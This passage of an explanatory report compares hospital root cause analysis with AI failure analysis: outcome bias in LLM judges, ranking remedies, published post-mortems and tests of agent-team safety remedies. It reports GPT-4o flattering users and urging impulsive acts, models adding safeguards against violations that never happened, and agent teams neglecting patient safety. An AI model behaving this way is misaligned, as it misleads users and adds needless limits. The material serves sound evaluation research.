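Zwaan and colleagues' two findings require different remedies. Clearer definitions or more training might improve agreement between reviewers, but would not necessarily remove the effect of knowing the outcome. Two reviewers, or two LLM judges, who are told that a diagnosis was wrong could agree perfectly and both name too many biases, so a high kappa would not rule out this effect. The model that coded the errors in OncoRounds was given the reference diagnoses, which may have led it to find more errors behind wrong answers.

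### When a judge knows that a run failed

AI developers usually tell their annotators and LLM judges the outcome too. In the research task called failure attribution, a judge receives a failed run and has to find the step responsible. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) defines the task as starting from a run that an evaluation has already marked as unsuccessful. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a dataset of 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Testing a judge only on such data does not measure whether it can recognise that a run contains no important error, or how often it would make an equally convincing case against a step in a run that succeeded.

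No published experiment appears to have given LLM judges the same trace with two different stated outcomes and compared the errors they named. The idea that they would respond as Zwaan and colleagues' physicians did is therefore an inference, which related experiments on models only partly support.

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found no shift towards the known outcome in a test of hindsight bias. The models estimated the chance of a possible consequence in 90 everyday situations. In separate sessions, Jhang told them that the consequence had happened and asked them to set this aside and estimate again. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave slightly lower estimates the second time. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher without the instruction to set the outcome aside than with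 it, so the instruction had some effect. These results may not apply to error analysis, because estimating a probability is a different task from finding fault in a long trace. By contrast, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 replication in which knowing the outcome affected models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than people's.

Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closest to a test of outcome bias. Each of its 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one that had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50–70%. A scripted agent used the better tool, which failed by chance, and a model wrote a lesson from this run. A fresh session of the same model then read either the lesson or an irrelevant note and chose a tool for the next run, with the full record of both tools in view. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson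 and 0.4% of the time after reading the note.

Six of the eleven models showed a clear effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3, while in the five from Anthropic and OpenAI it was small at most. The effect was much larger when the record did not state that failures were independent of each other, so a model could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed had developed a fault. The effect also depended on the instruction, which in its standard form asked for recovery procedures after a failure. A reminder that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was right reduced the rate of worse choices to 7.5%, and a neutral instruction that allowed the model to recommend no change reduced it to 3.1%.

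A request that assumes a failure can lead a model to invent one. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a board game in which every move was legal, described the games as failing, and offered a choice of safeguards. In some games a player had used the same square twice, which broke no rule. In 15 of 60 runs, the model added a safeguard against a violation that had never occurred. The models added no such safeguards when the researchers removed the repeated squares, stated that the rules were complete, or stopped describing the games as failures. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the result is weak evidence about models in general.

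A good outcome may mislead a judge in the opposite direction. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of LLM judges, which means a judge may ignore faulty reasoning when the final result is correct.

These experiments make it plausible that some judges find more faults when they know that a run failed. A developer could test its own judge for this effect by repeating Zwaan and colleagues' design. The judge would read the same refund trace in two separate sessions, once with a note that the customer had received the right amount and once with a note that she had received too little. The difference in the number of errors it named would measure the note's influence. The test would need many traces, with the later evidence that makes one of the notes obviously false removed.

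### Hiding the outcome from coders

To keep the outcome from influencing the coder, a team needs to separate two jobs. One person, or an automated check, decides whether each run succeeded. Someone else then codes a shuffled mix of failed and successful runs without seeing the verdicts, complaints or later corrections. In the wrong-refund case, the coder would see the six steps and both policy titles, but not the complaint the customer made two days later.

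People who have already handled a complaint cannot forget it, but they may be able to correct for it in part. Salmen and colleagues found that people who had judged in hindsight gave lower estimates when they were then told to judge as if they did not know the outcome. With a model, a developer can start a new session that has never contained the outcome instead of relying on an instruction to ignore it.

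Removing the outcome from a record doesn't always remove the effects of hindsight. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, examined benchmarks built from hospital records that doctors had written after they knew the diagnosis. Four language models named the right diagnosis group 25.4% of the time from a reconstruction of what was known on arrival, 39.7% from a summary of the kind used in such benchmarks, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge notes. Deleting disease names from all the texts left the gap almost unchanged.

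The later texts could reveal the diagnosis through the choice of symptoms and other details. However, the hospital's data contained no history written on arrival, so some of the additional facts may have been available at the bedside. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

AI developers can mostly avoid this problem by giving coders the original trace, recorded as events happened, instead of a support ticket or a summary written afterwards. But a trace can still show how the run ended, for instance if the agent apologises or the program crashes. In that case, the coder can read the trace one step at a time and judge each step before seeing the next. The AFTraj dataset tests judges this way. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, when required to raise an alarm as each run unfolded, first did so at the labelled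 step in about half of 163 failed runs.

Blinding can make errors harder to find, because an investigator who knows the outcome has a better idea of where to look. Someone who knows that the customer was $16 short will quickly find the deduction, while a blinded coder might accept it as shop policy. A reasonable compromise is to code each trace blind, then reveal the outcome and record any new findings separately. The team can use these later findings as leads, but shouldn't count them as independent evidence of a cause.

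Specific instructions can help a blinded judge find some faults it would otherwise miss. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs, including four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A fairly small model told to check every step flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, but the judge did not need to know the outcome to find them.

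### Coding successful runs as controls

Mohammadi's results also show how testing without controls can mislead. When the same model was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with those four types of fault. It could not have detected the faults, because the reply was the same with or without them. Mohammadi subtracted the share of clean originals that the model flagged, which showed that it flagged many runs whether or not they had a fault. A developer who tested it only on faulty runs would have wrongly concluded that it could detect these faults.

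The same subtraction can test whether a label has anything to do with failure. Suppose that 10% of an agent's runs fail, and that coders apply the label "stopped searching early" to 40% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones. In 1,000 runs, this gives:

| | Failed | Successful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the label | 40 | 315 | 355 |
| Without the label | 60 | 585 | 645 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

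Runs with the label fail 11.3% of the time (40 / 355), and runs without it fail 9.3% (60 / 645). Even if stopping early caused the whole difference and a repair removed it, the 355 labelled runs would still produce 33 failures, so the repair would prevent about 7 of the 100 failures. A team that read only the failures would see the label on 40 of them and might expect the repair to prevent most of those 40.

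The label would have been much more informative if it had appeared in only 5% of successful runs. Labelled runs would fail 47% of the time and the others 6.6%, and by the same calculation the repair would prevent about 34 failures. A team that examines only failed runs cannot tell these two situations apart, because the label appears in 40% of failures in both.

The difference between 40% and 35% could also be chance. If the team had coded 100 failed and 100 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to +18 percentage points. The team would need more than 700 of each to reduce the margin to five points either way, which would rarely be worthwhile for such a small difference. If a label's frequency differs greatly between failed and successful runs, a much smaller sample will show it.

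Controls work only if the coders don't know the outcome. In Zwaan and colleagues' experiment, participants identified even the least affected bias 73% more often when the diagnosis seemed wrong. If coders over-applied a label to failed runs by the same proportion, a label that really applied to 35% of all runs would appear in about 61% of the failed ones. Comparing those runs with the controls would then suggest an important cause where none existed.

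Plaum and colleagues recommend that hospitals review care whatever its outcome, partly because reviews of bad outcomes alone overlook poor care that happened to end well. Some AI researchers already examine successful runs as well as failed ones. MAST, a set of failure categories for groups of cooperating agents, includes verification failures, which also occur in runs that succeed. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), a method for improving the software around an agent, requires each suspected cause to be checked against records of related successful and failed tasks.

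### Labels that accompany failure without causing it

Comparing labels one at a time can make a real cause look unimportant if that cause does harm only in combination with something else. Suppose the shop codes all 50 of its refunds for opened goods and finds that the agent opened only one document in all 14 wrong refunds, but also in 30 of the 36 correct ones. Stopping early then looks like normal behaviour. But in those 30 cases the search had listed the new policy first. In the other six, the old policy came first, and the agent opened both documents and paid the right amount. Stopping early coincided with failure only when the old policy was at the top of the list, which fits Reason's account of weaknesses that do harm when they line up.

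The opposite mistake is to treat a label as a cause because it is common in failures and rare in successes. For example, difficult tasks may make an agent both search repeatedly and fail. Blinded coders would correctly find more repeated searching in the failed runs, but limiting searches would not make the tasks easier and might prevent some successes.

Xu and Gao found an extreme case in ALFAgent, a collection of 311 runs of a text-game agent. The dataset's creators had inserted an error at one step of each run and then let the run continue. In 310 of the runs, the faulty step was the last one with written reasoning. A rule that always chose the last step with reasoning was therefore right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored the content of the reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the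 researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

A coder who didn't know the outcomes could have accurately recorded where the reasoning stopped, but the missing reasoning was a by-product of how the dataset's creators had inserted the errors, and restoring it would not have corrected any of them. To find out whether a labelled feature matters, a developer has to change it, replay the run and see whether it still fails. Even a convincing diagnosis may fail this test. ReplayRCA, a benchmark that uses such replays, found a gap between explaining failures and preventing them.

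## Why do investigations end in weak remedies, and do fixes to models follow the pattern?

An investigation can identify the right causes and still fail to prevent a repeat if the hospital chooses a remedy that doesn't work. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes such a case. During a routine cataract operation, which replaces the clouded lens of an eye with an artificial one, an experienced surgeon's team implanted the wrong lens. Staff soon noticed and safely repeated the operation. Investigators found that the surgeon and an assistant had each brought a lens into the room, that the assistant's was the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that emphasised the surgeon's responsibility for selecting the lens, set up a training programme, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks.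 A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital selected the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

The investigators had named the second lens as a cause, but none of these remedies kept a second lens out of the room. They were mostly requests for staff to be more careful.

### The action hierarchy

The action hierarchy ranks remedies as strong, medium or weak. The less a remedy depends on people remembering to behave differently, the stronger it ranks. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals, developed the hierarchy in 2001 from a similar ranking in industrial safety. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) gives examples of remedies for two incidents. In one, a patient slid off a chair while nurses were washing him in the shower. In the other, a hospital sent a woman home without telling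 her own doctor that her chest X-ray needed repeating, and a year later she had advanced lung cancer.

| Strength | Fall in the shower | Missed X-ray result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Use a shower chair with straps that prevent sliding | Automatically flag such results in the discharge papers and require the doctor to acknowledge them |
| Medium | Identify patients at risk of falling and have extra staff help them | Explain the need for follow-up to every X-ray patient in a standard way, with written contact details |
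| Weak | Retrain the nurses in the showering procedure | Update the policy on communicating test results |

Some strong remedies make an error physically impossible, such as tubing that fits only the correct device. Remedies that look alike can also be ranked differently. The National Patient Safety Foundation rates having two nurses calculate a dose independently as medium, but having the second nurse review the first one's calculation as weak, probably because a reviewer who has seen an answer tends to accept it. The Foundation asks for at least one strong or medium action from every RCA. It accepts that weak actions, such as training staff to use a new pump, are often necessary, but doubts that they can sustain an improvement alone.

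In the lens case, the training, the protocol and the poster were all weak remedies, and the better documentation was at most a medium one. A strong remedy might have been a locked store that released only the lens matching the patient's record.

This ranking draws on engineering experience in other industries. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* that hospitals use such hierarchies despite very little evidence that strong remedies work better in health care. A remedy's rank therefore indicates how much it depends on people being careful, which is a reason to expect more or less of it, but the rank does not measure the remedy's effect.

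### How often hospitals choose weak remedies

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 root cause analyses (RCAs) from eight years at one American academic medical centre. Only 106 proposed any solutions. Training was the most common of the 731 solutions (20%), followed by changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event recurred during those years despite repeated RCAs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these events would have happened more often without the investigations.

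Three larger reviews graded recommendations with versions of the action hierarchy. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined every RCA of a serious event in Hong Kong's public hospitals over two years. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) took a random sample of investigations from three Australian states, all into incidents with the highest harm rating. About 39% used RCA, and the rest used other methods, including the London Protocol. Lea and colleagues pooled 11 studies of investigations by hospitals' own staff.

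| Review | Material | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwok and colleagues | 214 reports, 760 recommendations | 2% | 15% | 82% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 investigations, 1,006 recommendations | 6% | 51% | 43% |
| Lea and colleagues | 4,579 recommendations, of which 3,262 fitted the hierarchy | 7% | 28% | 65% |

The pooled figures include the Hong Kong data and Kellogg and colleagues' study, so the reviews are not fully independent. The Australian percentages are shares of 1,314 classifications rather than recommendations, because some recommendations fell into more than one category.

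All three reviews found few strong remedies, but the distinction between medium and weak is less clear. In Hong Kong, the two main reviewers' agreement on how to classify recommendations had a kappa of 0.647. In Australia, 250 of the 665 medium classifications were for reviewing or improving an existing policy or guideline. A new policy counts as weak in the National Patient Safety Foundation's version of the hierarchy, and a revised one depends just as much on staff reading and remembering it.

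Only 20% of the Australian investigations proposed even one strong remedy, and 14% made no recommendations at all. Counting recommendations instead could make hospitals look worse than they are, because one strong remedy may be enough for an incident.

### Why the remedies are weak

When an investigation blames a person, the remedy tends to target that person. In Hong Kong, 30% of the root causes were failures to follow a policy or guideline, which the reports called "violations". The term properly means a deliberate breach, but in many reports investigators used it for staff who had forgotten a step or had been unaware of the situation, without asking why. Training made up 61% of the recommendations. Kwok and colleagues note that the hospitals' central authority had last run its own RCA training in 2009.

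In almost every Australian report, the investigators stated that they had looked at the whole system. But 47% of the contributing factors they named concerned people, such as a clinician's decisions or communication within a team, and in 32 of the 300 investigations they named no other kind.

Peerally and colleagues list eight problems with RCA in health care:

1. The name suggests a single root cause, and tools such as timelines and the five whys encourage a simple chain of events.
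2. Local teams often lack the interviewing skills and safety expertise of professional accident investigators.
3. Deadlines, hierarchy and working relationships influence the report, and a team may stop at a cause that suits everybody.
4. Teams choose weak remedies, and hospitals often fail to carry them out. Estimates of the share they implement range from 45% to 70%.
5. Staff who reported the event, or who might face the same situation, often don't hear what the investigation found.
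6. Teams analyse one incident in one hospital at a time, so they miss patterns and may spend heavily on preventing a very rare event.
7. Hospitals promise not to blame anyone while disciplinary and legal proceedings continue, which confuses both staff and patients.
8. Many organisations contribute to an incident, including makers of drugs and equipment, but the hospital has no authority over them and ends up assigning the work to itself.

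They warn that an RCA can become a ritual that lets a hospital claim it has done something. The list also shows why better analysis alone would not produce better remedies. A team could know that two similar packages caused a mix-up and still put up a warning notice, because only the manufacturer can change the packaging.

#### Is the method at fault, or the way hospitals use it?

Peerally and colleagues want to improve RCA rather than abandon it. They argue that hospitals copied it from other industries without the conditions that made it work there, and they recommend professional investigators, joint analysis of similar incidents, and better methods for designing remedies. Some evidence supports them. Bowditch and colleagues cite research in which specialists in human factors (the study of how people interact with equipment and surroundings) found 15 or 16 contributing factors per aviation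 incident, while the Australian hospital investigations had a median of two. A group of seven Virginia hospitals added this expertise to its RCAs and reported remedies more resilient to human error, although it only compared results before and after the change.

England offers a harder test of this defence because it has had a national body of trained, independent investigators since 2016. In *From safety science to operational reality*, Peerally, Sutton and colleagues (2026) analysed a selection of its reports from 2021 and 2022. They rated 36 of the 39 recommendations weak and the other three medium. The investigators address national organisations, which mostly issue guidance. Weak national recommendations could still lead to strong local action, but the researchers' interviews suggest that they often don't. Investigators described softening recommendations that recipients called unachievable.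 Recipients complained that recommendations came without a business case or an estimate of the problem's size, and one said they were "drowning in" recommendations from all sources.

Trained, independent investigators may therefore explain causes better without producing strong remedies. Strong remedies also require the involvement of someone who can order a change and pay for it. An AI developer has an advantage because the engineers who investigate a failure can often change the software themselves. A business that rents its model is more like a hospital, since it cannot alter the model and may have little influence over the company that can.

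### Has root cause analysis reduced harm?

None of the 11 studies that Lea and colleagues reviewed provided evidence that investigations or their recommendations made care safer. The most favourable figures come from intensive care units in the Veterans Affairs system, where managers rated the results of 277 actions completed at their own hospitals. They judged that 47% had made things "much better", 37% "better", and none worse. These ratings are the managers' opinions and don't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

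A lack of evidence that RCA works does not show that it fails. The obvious measure is whether the same incident happens again, but hospitals miss many incidents, and the most serious types are rare. Suppose a hospital implants a wrong lens once every two years on average, and its remedy has no effect. If the incidents occur at random, there is still about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of a year without one. After such a year, the hospital would probably conclude that the remedy had worked.

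A hospital can check whether staff use a new chair or follow a new procedure. An AI developer can run the repaired system on thousands of test cases in a day, so it has less excuse for not knowing whether a remedy worked.

### What developers did after three failures

AI companies sometimes publish post-mortems, their own accounts of what went wrong and what they will change. As with RCA reports, the organisation responsible for the failure investigates itself and decides what to disclose.

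#### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

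OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several factors that contributed to the release of a sycophantic model update. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model in training, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Results from the existing tests and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the update.

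OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, let behavioural problems block a release even when other results look good, give more weight to expert testers, and try some updates on volunteers first. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and system prompts. OpenAI published both statements within a week of the rollback, too soon to show whether the new process worked. It also gave no measurements to support its view that the emergency prompt had removed much of the harm.

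#### Three infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

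Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, and could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed the deeper compiler fault, which Reason would have called a latent condition.

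Users noticed the decline before Anthropic understood it. The company's tests were not sensitive enough to detect it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. Anthropic also had no reliable way to connect a rise in complaints to a recent change.

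Engineers corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate calculation that had triggered the compiler fault with an exact but slightly less efficient one. They also added a test for unexpected characters. For the longer term, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing of the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on broad evaluations of the model and appeared to lack unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code.

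Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company saw no continuing problems, and on 17 September that it had resolved the incident. This is limited evidence that the problems were fixed, because the company's monitoring had missed the original decline.

#### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

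| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent | Reversed on 7 April |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions after an hour's inactivity | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, so the agent seemed forgetful | Fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | Told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Coding quality fell | Removed on 20 April |

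The second change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff. It affected only sessions left idle, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the third change. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

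Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version, run broad tests on every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually. It also tested one remedy against the past failure, which few hospitals could do. Its automated code reviewer found the bug in the original code when running on Claude Opus 4.7 with access to all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. However, the engineers already knew that this code contained a bug, and the post does not include the reviewer's rate of false alarms on sound code. One customer quoted in Fortune (2026) appreciated the post-mortem but did not trust that Anthropic had resolved everything.

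#### Strong repairs, weaker prevention

Both companies reversed most of the harmful changes. This is a strong remedy because it removes the cause for every user at once, and hospitals seldom have an equivalent. But a reversal only restores the earlier state, and to prevent future failures the companies relied mainly on more tests, closer monitoring and new review procedures, many of which resemble the medium and weak remedies in hospital reports. OpenAI's promise to block a release when experts have doubts also depends on managers accepting a delay despite good test results, which they declined to do in April 2025.

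In September 2025 Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, but in spring 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce a decline that users had noticed. This looks like the repeated events that Kellogg and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the earlier remedies failed. Those remedies concerned the servers, which Anthropic quickly ruled out as the cause in 2026. The new faults were in the software around the model, where the remedies may not have applied, much as a hospital might make one ward safer and leave the next unchanged.

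### Ranking the remedies for a model

The action hierarchy needs some adaptation for AI because its levels are meant for human errors. Remedies for a model can instead be ranked by how little they depend on the model changing its behaviour. Removing a permission or enforcing a check in code is then strong, release tests and monitors are medium, and prompt instructions are weak. The table applies this ranking to the wrong refund.

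| Strength | Kind of remedy | For the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Remove a permission | The agent can no longer pay less than the purchase price unless an employee approves the deduction |
| Strong | Enforce a check in code | The refund tool calculates the amount from the current policy and rejects any other figure |
| Medium | Test before release | Before each change to the agent, the shop runs it on refunds for which the search returns two conflicting policies |
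| Medium | Monitor live use | The system alerts an employee whenever a refund is below the purchase price |
| Weak | Instruct the model | The prompt tells the agent to open every policy on the subject and apply the newest |

Tests and monitors are medium-strength remedies because they find only the failures that somebody thought to look for, and somebody must then act on the results. OpenAI, for example, had many tests but none for sycophancy. Unlike a poster on a hospital wall, a prompt instruction reaches the model on every run, but the model may still not follow it. In the AI Security Institute's tests, two agents ignored an instruction to call a tool every turn.

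Prompt instructions can also do harm. Anthropic's instruction to limit the length of answers was meant to reduce wordiness, but it made the agent worse at programming. Still, a developer can change a prompt within minutes, so an instruction is a reasonable stopgap. OpenAI used one this way on the night before its rollback.

The human side of the refund case still fits the original hierarchy. Adding the missing step to the shop's publishing procedure would be a weak remedy, because an employee could forget it. A strong remedy would be software that blocked publication of a new policy until the employee had retired the old one. Anthropic saw a similar difference with the default effort setting. It first added notices telling users that they could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default. Changing the default back solved the problem without relying on users to change the setting themselves.

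A highly ranked remedy can still be wrong. Suppose the shop had programmed the 20% deduction into its refund tool in February and forgotten to update it in March. The tool would then have underpaid all 50 customers who returned opened goods, whereas the agent underpaid 14. Peerally and colleagues call it "risk migration" when a remedy for one risk creates another. Strong remedies can also be less practical in daily use. If many refunds involve legitimate deductions, sending each one to an employee would remove much of the reason for having an agent.

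This shop could sensibly have the refund tool read the percentage from the same record that staff edit when the policy changes, so that nobody has to update two places. The shop could then keep the monitor to catch mistakes in that record.

### Where retraining belongs

The action hierarchy ranks retraining staff as a weak remedy, but the objections to it apply less to retraining a model. The usual objection is that training some staff leaves their colleagues untrained, but an update reaches every copy of a model. The National Patient Safety Foundation also objects that wider training loses its effect as staff leave and memories fade, whereas a model retains an update from one customer to the next.

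However, unlike a check in code, retraining does not guarantee the new behaviour. It usually makes the right action more likely, but an unusual request may still produce the old error. Its side effects can also be hard to foresee. The ratings that OpenAI added to GPT-4o's training were meant to make the model more useful, but they probably helped make it flatter people. The consequences were widespread within two days, which would seldom happen after a poor training session for nurses.

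Retraining therefore belongs in the medium group, provided the developer also tests the new model on tasks other than the one being fixed. Without those tests, it should rank below a prompt instruction, which is easier to inspect and remove. Retraining best suits a general habit that causes failures in many settings, such as stopping after one document when several are relevant. It would be a poor way to teach the agent this shop's refund rule, because the rule could change again next month.

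### Testing remedies on teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried many remedies for the same problem and measured the results, which hospital reviews almost never do. The problem was that a team of AI agents can make less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. In their main experiment, a manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coder agents. The program decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

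Under the instructions, the program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would then be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. To stay within the budget, the program could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

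Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught and ran most combinations of model and remedy about 30 times. With Claude Mythos Preview, the ordinary team scored about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 with Sonnet 4.6 and 5 with Opus 4.1.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not improve the result. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also failed, as did telling coders to pass concerns to the manager. A group chat helped somewhat with two models.

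Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The manager told this agent to make sure the finished program met the safety goal, and authorised it to change any file. This was effective with three of the five models and uneven with the other two. The only reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and also have the manager write a document before work began, setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. This brought the teams' safety scores back to the range of single agents' scores.

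The failed remedies resemble those the hospital chose after the first wrong lens, when it emphasised double checks and personal responsibility. The safety lead's success fits the National Patient Safety Foundation's advice to put one named person in charge of each action.

#### Why a lead helped

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often. They tended to keep to their own part of the job and ignore problems elsewhere or leave them to others. Across the models, a single agent scored on average 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The same adjustment reduced the safety lead's benefit from 26 points to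 6.

The document's benefit fell only from 15 points to 14 after this adjustment. The document probably made each coder more cautious without making anyone check the whole program, which would explain why it worked well alongside a lead. The evidence about mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that the remedies worked, because the researchers chose which teams had a lead but not which teams tested the program. Something else about a run could have affected both its testing and its score.

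The results were less clear in a second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The combination of lead and document was again the most reliable remedy, but it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap with only one model. In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals, which another model scored on ethics. An independent ethics lead raised the scores of Opus 4.1's team above those of the single agent. All the experiments used Anthropic's models, so the remedies may work differently on others.

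#### A complication for the ranking

The safety lead existed only because of instructions, which are weak in the ranking of model remedies. The review steps were enforced more firmly, since a coder could not finish its part until the reviewer approved it, yet the lead was more effective. Enforcement guaranteed a review, but it did not make the reviewer run the complete program on patient data, which was the check the teams were missing.

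A developer should therefore first ask whether a remedy addresses what went wrong, and use the ranking only to choose between remedies that do. In the sepsis task, a stronger version of the lead's job would be a release check, written in code, that runs the finished program on separate patient records and rejects the program if it catches fewer than 95% of the sepsis cases. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test such a check. The check would have forced the agents to exceed the budget, so somebody would have had to decide in advance that safety mattered more than the budget.

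## What does error clustering offer, and where does it mislead?

Developers have to decide which failures to work on before they can choose a remedy, and a busy agent may produce thousands of failures a month. Error clustering helps them decide by building categories from the failures themselves. Researchers did this by hand long before language models existed, and models can now do most of it.

### Grouping failures by hand

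The error analysis that Husain and Shankar recommend is a form of open coding, a method from social research in which each note is called a code. The researcher merges codes that describe the same thing, splits any that cover two different things, and keeps reading until new records add no new categories.

Merging is the hardest part because the same notes can be grouped in several ways. Suppose the shop's staff read the agent's failures and write "deducted 20% under the lapsed policy", "quoted last year's delivery charge" and "refused a refund after miscounting the days". They could merge the first and third by subject, as "refund errors", or the first and second by what went wrong, as "used an expired document". The second grouping is more useful to an engineer, since one repair to the document store could prevent both failures.

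MAST, the set of failure categories for teams of agents, began with open coding. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) coded more than 150 traces and merged the codes into a draft list. When annotators first applied the list independently, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.24. After revisions to the definitions, it reached 0.92 and 0.84 in later rounds. Annotators who had not taken part in those revisions might agree less.

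The final version of the paper lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. It presents a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces, far more than people could easily label by hand, so the researchers developed an LLM judge to help with the labelling. The judge's agreement with human annotators rose from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.77 once its prompt included examples.

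Cemri and colleagues also used the categories to improve ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Its reviewing agents made only superficial checks. For example, they checked whether a chess program compiled, but not whether it followed the rules of chess. Clearer definitions of the agents' roles raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and a redesign with stronger checking raised it by 15.6. The changes helped, but engineers might have thought of them without a taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues concluded that many of the failures need more complex solutions.

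Poor checking also occurs in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, "incorrect verification" appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of the gap is due to the label's definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has necessarily failed. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also had the label, so a team that read only the failed runs would overestimate how many failures better checking could prevent.

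### Grouping inputs instead of errors

Older machine-learning systems often returned only a category, such as "collapsed lung" or "normal", so developers had no reasoning to read. Instead, they looked for groups of inputs on which the system did badly. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, for example, found that a system for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on X-rays of patients without a chest drain. Doctors insert the drain as treatment, so the system was weakest on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

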